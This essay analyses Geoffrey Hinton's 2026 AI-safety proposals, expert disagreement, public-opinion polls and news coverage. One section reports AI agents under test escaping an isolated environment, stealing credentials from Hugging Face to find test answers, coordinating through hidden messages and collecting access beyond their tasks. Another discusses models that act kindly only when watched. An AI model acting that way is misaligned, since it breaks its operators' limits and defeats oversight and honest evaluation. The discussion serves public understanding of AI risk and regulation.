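Hinton's best-known proposal is a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He made it on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, though many people learned of it from his Guardian interview that November. He got the idea at the closed Senate briefing in September, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the podcast. Shibu (2026) covered the proposal for business readers in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, two days after the episode.

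He told the Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm before it is released". Tom's Guide also quotes him comparing AI with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He said thalidomide had taught people that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it", and that the big technology companies wanted AI treated as thalidomide had been.

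The history supports his argument more strongly than he suggested. West Germany didn't require approval for new drugs, and in 1957 a company there began selling thalidomide as a sedative. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and around 10,000 children were born with serious defects before the company withdrew it in 1961. Another company wanted to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety, and it never went on sale there. A small number of American children were harmed, far fewer than in West Germany, mostly because companies had given samples to doctors.

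A drug, however, has a limited set of uses. Its maker gives it to patients with a particular disease and compares them with similar patients who receive a placebo or another treatment. People use the same chatbot to draft letters, look for new materials, keep themselves company and write fraudulent emails. The net benefit of such a model would be something like

$$N=\sum_u f_u\,(b_u-h_u)-p\,L ,$$

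where $f_u$ is how often people put the model to use $u$, $b_u$ and $h_u$ are the average benefit and harm each time, $p$ is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and $L$ is the loss if it does.

Researchers could estimate some of the benefits and harms, for example by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors and seeing whose patients did better. But nobody knows before release how often people will use a model for each purpose. The benefits and harms also go to different people, and statistics can't settle how many well-written letters make up for one teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself. A regulator would have to make that judgement, as the FDA does in a milder form when it approves a drug with dangerous side effects.

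The probability of a catastrophe is harder still. If a company runs $n$ independent tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure rules out rates above about one in 1,000. By the same calculation, a company would need three million tasks without an escape attempt to show that a model tries to escape in fewer than one task in a million. A company could run that many, but a model that performed a billion tasks a day might still make up to 1,000 attempts daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, and Bengio's International AI Safety Report gives reason to doubt that. The method cannot be used for extinction, because showing that the risk was below 1%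 would require observing about 300 worlds in which no extinction occurred.

Hinton is asking for statistical evidence about a danger whose probability he can only guess. A regulator could refuse every model whose makers can't rule out a catastrophe, but then the approval system would amount to a ban. It could instead leave out the probability of a catastrophe because nobody can measure it, but then it might protect people from bad medical advice and miss the danger that Hinton left Google to talk about.

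Regulators of nuclear power stations work between these extremes. They accept a safety case, a structured argument that a design is safe, with evidence for each step. An AI company might argue that its model can't escape even when experts help it try. This kind of argument works for weak models and gets harder to make as models become more capable, so the regulator would at least get stricter at the right time.

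An approval system that applied only at release would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running on a model that OpenAI was still testing. Hinton's proposal, as he worded it for the Guardian, concerns only what happens before release. Drug law also covers the testing stage. American companies must notify the FDA before they first try a new drug on people, and the agency can stop them. An equivalent rule for AI would require a permit before training a very large model or giving it access to the internet.

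Company heads have objected in principle to requiring government approval. Altman told the US Senate in May 2025 that a European-style approval system could be "disastrous", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. He has a fair point about speed, because the FDA's standard review takes about ten months and the leading companies now replace their best models faster than that.

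But American officials have already restricted AI models. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials judged that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. A government that does this case by case already has some of the powers of Hinton's regulator, but it lacks a published standard that companies can prepare for.

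### Testing without a veto

Hinton also supports a proposal that Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched in New York on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders signed it at first, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. By early November 33 countries supported it, according to the Hungarian site Portfolio.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

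The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" tests, but a company can drop a test it imposes on itself. They also don't say what should happen to a model that fails. Hinton's regulator would keep it off the market, whereas under this proposal a company could publish a terrible result and release the model the next day. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call is not binding and doesn't specify any thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

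Stubb wants the institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he is willing to set it up outside the UN if that stops people rejecting it. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and impossible to copy, but anyone who steals a finished AI model can copy it onto a few hard drives. AI inspectors would therefore have to track chips and arrive before training ended.

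France and Britain did sign the later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to it on 9 November. Google, Meta and the American government did not. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", so the promise covers the stage that approval before release would miss.

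The promise applies only to models "within their control". Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, publish models for anyone to download, and a company can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without specifying who decides this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement. The complaint is justified, since the declaration sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

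### Making AI care, and paying for safety

A strict regulator would keep dangerous models off the market, but somebody would still have to work out how to build a safe one. Hinton suggests giving AIs a maternal instinct, which means making them "so they really care about us", as he told the Telegraph in October 2026. He expects company heads to resist the idea because they assume people must always remain in charge, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

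Hinton hasn't said how to make an AI care about people. That would require a way to train it to care and a way to check that the training had worked. IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. Companies train models largely by rewarding good behaviour. Suppose this training could produce either a model that cares about people or one that has learned to act as if it does whenever someone might be watching. Both would behave well and earn the same rewards, so the training wouldn't favour the model that cares.

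Testing the finished model wouldn't settle the matter either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model cares, after it has behaved kindly in a test, are

$$\frac{P(\text{cares})}{P(\text{pretends})}\times\frac{P(\text{kind in test}\mid\text{cares})}{P(\text{kind in test}\mid\text{pretends})} .$$

If both kinds of model are certain to behave kindly in a test, the second fraction is 1, and even a thousand successful tests do not change the odds. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said of such a system, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Some researchers hope to find signs of pretence by examining the network, but they can't yet identify its motives reliably.

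A superintelligence might also rewrite its own program and delete the maternal instinct. Hinton doubts it would, because most human mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings, even for an easier life, knowing that their children would suffer. The argument is good, but it applies to any goal. A system whose main goal was to raise a company's sales would also keep that goal, because sales would fall without it. If Hinton is right, a superintelligence will keep whatever goals it has once it can protect them, so its makers would have to get the instinct right the first time.

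Research might eventually produce a method, and Hinton has asked companies to pay for more of it. His "comparable resources" of May 2023 had become a third of a company's computing power by April 2025, when he spoke to CBS News. The cost is easier to picture as a delay. If a company's computing power doubles every year and it gives up a third of it, the remaining two thirds will grow back to the original amount after

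$$\log_2\frac{1}{2/3}\approx0.58\ \text{years},$$

or about seven months. (This assumes that the company was spending nothing on safety before.) Hinton's modest-sounding request would set a company back by about as long as the pause he called unrealistic, though it would get research in return.

Auditors would need a definition of safety research. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably counts as alignment and also improves the product, so a company could reach a third partly by relabelling existing work. A company might also fail to keep its pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then broke up the team less than a year later. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received a fifth. Nobody can say whether a third would be enough, because nobody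 knows how difficult the problem is.

### The argument about China

Portfolio reports that Donald Trump rejects international rules for AI and wants companies to regulate themselves, citing competition with China. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he argues that slowing down would give China the advantage. This argument assumes that China would continue if America slowed, that it would then catch up or take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans than the risks of racing.

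The argument is strongest against measures that only American companies would have to follow, such as devoting a third of their computing to safety. It is weaker against Hinton's regulator, because Chinese companies would need approval to sell their models in America, as foreign drug makers do. But the regulator would have no authority over what those companies or the Chinese army did in China.

The argument that slowing down would let China pull ahead is weaker against a treaty that binds both the United States and China, since China would have to slow down too. The sensible objection to a treaty is that China might cheat, and whether it could do so undetected depends on the inspectors. Stubb told Politico that both countries would benefit from guardrails.

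Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether the two countries are in one depends on how dangerous it is to race. Suppose that slowing down together is worth $S$ to a country, that racing alone and winning is worth $W$, and that racing leads with probability $q$ to a catastrophe that costs the country $L$. If its rival is slowing down, the country gains by racing only when

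$$(1-q)W-qL>S, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{W-S}{W+L}.$$

With made-up values of $W=3$, $S=2$ and $L=10$, racing is the better choice if $q$ is below about 8%. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% will want to race even if China has stopped. Somebody who puts it at Hinton's 10 to 20% will want to stop if China does, and will care mostly about how to verify that China has stopped. So the two could disagree about what America should do even if they agreed on every fact about China.

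Hinton used to cite China as a reason why stopping was hopeless. In his Channel 4 interview of November 2026, he refused to accept it as a reason for companies to carry on. These positions are compatible, because someone can expect China to continue and still think that America shouldn't race. But he had clearly become less willing to treat that expectation as decisive.

### What Hinton changed his mind about

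In May 2023 Hinton told the Guardian that he was "not optimistic" that anything could be done (quoted in Fortune, 2023). On 60 Minutes that October he said, "I can't see a path that guarantees safety" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Hinton was already making specific requests in October 2023, when he joined Bengio and others in calling on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it a month later. Hinton started talking about maternal instincts for AI in August 2025 and signed the superintelligence statement that October.

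In October 2026 Hinton proposed an AI regulator modeled on drug regulators and signed the letter about containment standards. In November he backed the Finnish-led call and told Channel 4 that the race should slow down. He added that companies should not let AI systems build their own successors without strict rules and reliable safeguards.

Hinton mostly moved from remedies to requests. He still knows of no method for building a superintelligence that people could safely live with. A government or company can provide a regulator, a larger research budget or an international standard while scientists look for that method. He could have asked for most of these in May 2023, and had already begun to with his tweet about resources.

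Hinton seems to have changed his mind about slowing down. He dismissed the pause in 2023, and the title of WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* includes his view that it is "far too late" to stop AI. In a more recent remark to CNN, quoted by Tom's Guide, he called it "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understand how to live with them.

Separating superintelligence, which could wait, from AI in general, which in October 2026 he still thought unstoppable and too useful to give up, does not fully reconcile these statements. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the laboratories could have gone on improving and selling everything else. He rejected the pause as politically hopeless when the companies showed no sign of wanting it. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking his own industry to slow down, and a slower race looked more realistic.

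## Why a scientist's warning is believed or doubted

Very few people who hear Geoffrey Hinton warn about AI can check his claims. Most have never trained a neural network, and nobody can test a superintelligence because none exists. Listeners therefore have to decide whether to take his word for it. Philosophers call this kind of trust reliance on testimony, and it is common, since hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes cancer has personally verified it.

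Newspaper profiles of Hinton tend to invite the same argument for believing him:

1. He helped to invent the technology, so he understands it better than almost anyone.
2. He gave up a post at Google in order to speak.
3. He gains nothing by warning people.
4. People should therefore believe him.

His leaving Google and having nothing to gain would suggest that he is honest, and his role in inventing the technology would suggest that he is competent. Listeners need evidence of both, because a scientist with only one of these qualities could still mislead them, either by mistake or by lying.

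The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them. Hinton's credentials are outstanding, but his track record and his colleagues' agreement with him are more mixed.

### An inventor's forecasts

Hinton's expertise helps most with the early steps of his argument, such as how copies of a network share what they learn, and much less with whether a system will seek control or whether governments will act in time. Karl Benz, who built one of the first petrol cars, could similarly have explained why an engine had stalled, but he had no special insight into suburbs or oil wars.

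Hinton's best-known forecast has held up poorly. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (recalled in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). But the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and an economist who studies doctors' jobs told Fortune (2026) that there is a "huge shortage" of them. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have started to run short of radiologists in about 2021, when he expected AI to be outperforming them.

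Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He has a point about the direction, since one radiologist at the Mayo Clinic uses an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image. But radiologists do more than read images, and demand for their work has grown. Hinton misjudged the profession more than he misjudged the software, as one would expect of a computer scientist.

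He made the opposite mistake about AI in general. TechPowerUp repeats his admission that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. So he expected AI too soon in one case and, by his own later judgement, too late in the other. Two forecasts are a short record, but they give no sign that he always leans towards alarm. They do suggest that his dates are very rough and could be too early or too late.

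Other experts have no better claim to predict the future. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, includes expert opinion as one of its arguments. It also includes the objection that AI Impacts knows of no relevant group of experts that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. One of its readers complained on the forum LessWrong that AI researchers' dates for advanced AI differ by 20 years if the question changes slightly. These objections apply equally to an expert who is sure that nothing will go wrong. They are reasons to be uncertain, and people who are uncertain about a catastrophe still have to decide what to do about it.

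### What he gave up and what he gains

Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left Google to speak freely (Reuters, *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*, 2023). Resigning is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would have stayed. An engineer of 30 who resigns in protest may lose a career and a fortune, but Hinton was 75 and wanted to retire anyway, so he might well have left Google that year even if he had nothing to warn about.

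He has gained from both his work on AI and his warnings about it. Fortune (2023) reports that he joined Google in 2013 when it bought his company for $44 million, so he had profited from neural networks well before he warned against them. The warnings have made him far more famous outside computer science. A cynic could add that saying his invention may end humanity makes the invention sound more important.

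None of this gives much reason to think that Hinton is lying. He already had a Turing Award and plenty of money, and he told the New York Times, in remarks repeated by Fortune, that he regretted his life's work. People rarely say that to impress anyone. A fairer premise is that he gains little he didn't already have. The same can't be said of the heads of AI companies, because an alarming claim about a product may also advertise it.

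Interests can bias sceptics too. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for much of the time he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover, and Meta had good commercial reasons to want people to stay calm. If having an interest disqualified an expert, hardly anyone who understands these systems could comment on them.

The more serious weakness in the argument is that a sincere scientist can still be wrong. Hinton's critics think he is mistaken, but few accuse him of lying.

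### When prize-winners disagree

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, thinks the danger overblown. A listener could try to combine their testimony. Suppose an expert would warn the public with probability $a$ if the danger were serious and with probability $b$ if it were not. A warning then multiplies the odds of serious danger by $a/b$, and a denial multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. With the invented values $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$, two warnings and one denial multiply the odds by

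$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^2\times\frac{0.2}{0.6}=\frac{4}{3}.$$

On these numbers, the three prize-winners' opinions nearly cancel out, and a listener who began at 10% would end at about 13%. Even that small rise assumes that Hinton and Bengio made up their minds independently, though they have worked on the same ideas for decades.

Three famous people are a poor sample of a profession, however. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the results for one wording of the question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The 1,321 researchers who answered it put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% in the median and 16.2% on average. The gap between those figures is informative. Half of the researchers said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least

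$$\frac{16.2-0.5\times5}{0.5}\approx27\% .$$

A politician who quotes either "about 5%" or 16% as the opinion of the field is hiding a wide split.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out where the split comes from. He emailed 1,090 people with training or publications in machine learning, and 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas. (Despite the title, he reports no p(doom) figures.)

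The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other experts see advanced AI as an agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, 43% that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 51% that advanced AI will develop those drives.

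But 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements, since 43% and 77% add up to 120%.

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the name for Hinton's point that control is useful for almost any goal. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. His abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Among the experts who knew the idea, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some sceptics may not know the arguments.

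That may be true of some of them, but it can't explain much of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing the idea and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which squared means that the two share about 5% of their variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the survey. His averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. They were less familiar than the academics with some standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and blame the worry on ignorance of engineering.

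Experts also disagree about what current methods can achieve. Only 27% of the sample thought they could produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. Safety researchers agreed much more strongly than academics, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 on a five-point scale. Someone who thinks current methods can't get that far has little reason to fear their further development. Time will probably settle this disagreement, unlike most of the argument about AI's goals.

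Field then tested whether reading a warning would change experts' minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an essay on technological risk by the programmer Bill Joy, a vivid near-future account by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph.

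Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist persuasion. His experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people carried on past the readings to the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If one compares just the final answers of two groups that size, the smallest difference that a standard test would detect four times in five is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{22}}\approx0.84$$

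standard deviations. Frightening health messages shift people by about 0.29 on average, as Tannenbaum and colleagues found, so a warning that worked as well as those would probably have escaped notice here. Asking the same people before and after improves the odds somewhat, though not by enough to make the null result persuasive.

### Telling the public what experts think

People who worry about AI often justify their concern by pointing to experts who share it. In 2024 AI Impacts tested that argument and nine others on about 570 Americans in four polls, the main one with about 500 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, respondents gave their p(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their p(doom) again.

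In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising p(doom). The most effective arguments were about familiar human problems becoming unmanageable, such as people using AI to develop dangerous technologies or events moving too fast to control. Arguments about a new and hostile kind of agent were the next most effective.

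It would be easy to conclude that Americans don't trust experts, but the argument itself suggests a better explanation. It told people that typical experts put "substantial credence" on extinction or similar disempowerment, and gave 5% as an example. Respondents' own estimates before reading anything had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. As a reader who commented on the poll pointed out, the experts' figure may have pulled people down. Someone at 24% who moves a tenth of the way towards the experts ends at

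$$24-0.1\times(24-5)\approx22\% .$$

On this reading, the argument failed to frighten people because they believed it. It told them that experts were less worried than they were, so they sensibly became a little less worried. If so, respondents who began below 5% should have moved up, which anyone could check because AI Impacts published its data. Quoting Hinton's 10 to 20% might have worked better than quoting the typical researcher, though even his figure was lower than the average respondent's first answer.

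The ranking may also be mostly noise. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and because respondents were split among eleven texts (ten arguments and a control), only about 45 people read each one. If 20% of those readers moved up and 15% moved down, that would be nine people against seven. Even over the whole poll, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time.

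AI Impacts introduced the control text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Strangely, respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Some may have meant that they agreed about the music, in which case asking how "compelling" it was was a poor choice of question. It did much worse on p(doom), where only two arguments raised people's estimates less. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

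The way people entered their answers also mattered. Respondents who chose from buttons gave much lower probabilities than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. In the first poll, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. A p(doom) that depends this much on the design of a web page is hardly a settled belief, and many people may not have one until a pollster asks.

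A longer hearing may be more persuasive. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, estimates of the risk rose by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. However, the audience had chosen to come and already put the risk at about 50% on average. Soares also helped write the study, so it needs repeating with other speakers and researchers. The result still fits the idea that people who can't assess an expert may be able to assess an argument if someone spends an hour with them and answers their questions.

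### Why people reject the one-sentence statement

Since the Center for AI Safety's statement relies on the names beneath it, one might expect people who reject the statement to distrust the names. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. It sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count under more than one. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives these shares:

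| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of it | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Distrust of the signatories isn't among the themes, but that doesn't prove that people trusted them. Rethink Priorities asked for reactions to the sentence, so respondents had little reason to discuss who had signed it. Rethink Priorities also warns that people tend to invent reasons after the fact. Still, most of the objections were about AI or about priorities, and a better-known signatory would not have answered them.

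Many objectors disputed AI's ranking beside pandemics and nuclear war more than the danger itself. They thought the comparison was exaggerated, and several mentioned climate change as a more urgent problem. The Center had added the comparison to convey how serious the risk was, but it seems to have given these readers something to reject. Younger objectors were much more likely than older ones to prefer other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%).

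Flat disbelief was uncommon. The objectors were about 31% of everyone Rethink Priorities asked, so those who denied that AI would cause extinction were only about 7% of the whole sample. (The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population, so even this is approximate.)

Some commenters misunderstood software in a way that Hinton corrects in interviews. They wrote that AI will only do what its programmers tell it, or asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Hinton has answers to both, and a scientist can teach people how a network learns without asking them to defer to his judgement about the future. The most common objections need a different reply, because explaining neural networks won't persuade someone who would rather spend the money on the climate.

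The "not yet" objection is now the most dated. One respondent had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that this still hadn't happened 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. In 2023 the only reply to them was a forecast, which they could accept or reject on the forecaster's word, but by the summer of 2026 there was an actual event to discuss.

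### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes stolen credentials, access to a limited set of internal data, and a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, in a computing environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers. In August OpenAI added that agents meant to work separately had been leaving one another messages and dividing up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the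 road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and describes the dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three outside investigators, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, also concluded that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days.

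Most people also know about this event only through testimony, but this testimony is more reliable. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company responsible, had different interests, and Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI had admitted anything. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two old colleagues. However, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, its agents left their first message in May and were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July, so the public depends largely on the company's word for the weeks outside that period.

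The event supports some steps of Hinton's argument but not others. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a clear case of a system forming subgoals that nobody gave it and acquiring the means to do more. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they wanted to rule anyone. Experts who hold that people can always turn AIs off could point out that OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, though those who doubt this would reply that the company took weeks to notice.

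### Warnings against events

In the summer of 2026, the American research firm Engagious compared how ordinary listeners reacted to the two kinds of evidence, partly by accident. It played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to record their reactions moment by moment. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

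The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the references to the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. The firm called the effect "sizable" and found it among men and women on both sides. Listeners in August were horrified by a danger that listeners in July had treated as conjecture.

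Engagious had expected to win people's trust by starting with problems they already recognised, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moving on to catastrophe. It found that the move to catastrophe didn't work without a real example. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay written when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was alarming its users, had similarly argued that frightening behaviour by AI systems could shift the public debate, and that people who care about safety should prepare for such moments without becoming fear-mongers.

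The comparison is suggestive at best. These were focus groups, and Engagious doesn't report how many people were in them or give any scores. The August script also differed in other ways. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did well. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could differences between the people in the two rounds. Engagious was also looking for an effective message in favour of safety rules, so it had some reason to welcome a good result.

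The firm also did not test a warning from a scientist. All three men in the July script had run AI companies, so conservatives could doubt them for reasons that hardly apply to Hinton. Conservatives might have believed a retired professor like him more readily, but they might also have believed him less, because he is openly scornful of Donald Trump and scientists seem to lose trust when they take sides between politicians.

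Listeners in the July round supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. So people can reject the danger scientists warn about and still support the policies they propose, perhaps because of worries about jobs or children. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" as an idea but liked specific measures better. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

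Most of the listeners in August had not heard of the break-in before they joined their group, although Hugging Face had disclosed it at least four weeks earlier.

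## How news media report the warnings

People who missed the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 could learn of it from Hinton's interview with the Guardian, in which he compared it to Three Mile Island. The Guardian published the interview on 3 November, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, and other outlets soon rewrote it in at least a dozen languages. Many readers probably saw only a rewrite, so what they knew of his warning depended on what one journalist had chosen to keep.

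### One interview in nine versions

Six passages in the interview affect how a reader would take the warning. Hinton said that people might have been better off never developing AI. He forecast a "Chernobyl" that year or the next, and accused three company heads of caring more about money than about the risks. He was hopeful about the "wonderful future" AI could bring and about people's chances of preventing the worst ("My gut is that we're still in control"). He also asked for a regulator like the one for drugs.

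Nine complete rewrites show which of these passages news outlets kept. Two are from the English-language technology sites Tom's Guide and TechRadar (*‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing*). The others are from NDTV in India (*Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*), Știrile ProTV in Romania (*„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*), 444 in Hungary, iefimerida in Greece, the newspapers Prothom Alo in Bangladesh and Kommersant in Russia, and Atom Heart Magazine in Italy.

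| Outlet | Better off without AI | "Chernobyl" | Company heads | "Wonderful future" | "Still in control" | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prothom Alo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechRadar | Yes | Only as Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NDTV | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Știrile ProTV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A different plan |
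| Atom Heart Magazine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only as an "implicit" request |
| 444 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| iefimerida | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kommersant | Yes | Yes | Yes | In passing | No | No |

Eight of the nine versions left out the regulator Hinton wanted, which was the most common omission, and five left out the remark about still being in control. All nine kept the remark about being better off without AI and the attack on the company heads. Știrile ProTV did report that Hinton backs the testing plan of Finland's president, but that plan gives nobody the power to keep a model off the market. Atom Heart Magazine said the request for rules was implicit in his message, but he had described the agency he wanted and the evidence it should demand.

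Nine articles are a small sample, and nobody drew them at random. Even if somebody had, one article in nine would be compatible with a true share $p$ as high as the solution of

$$(1-p)^9+9p(1-p)^8=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 48\% .$$

Some other outlets did report the proposal. HK01 quoted it at length, including the comparison with thalidomide, and the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber covered it in half a sentence. Știrile ProTV wrote far more than half a sentence but left the proposal out, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

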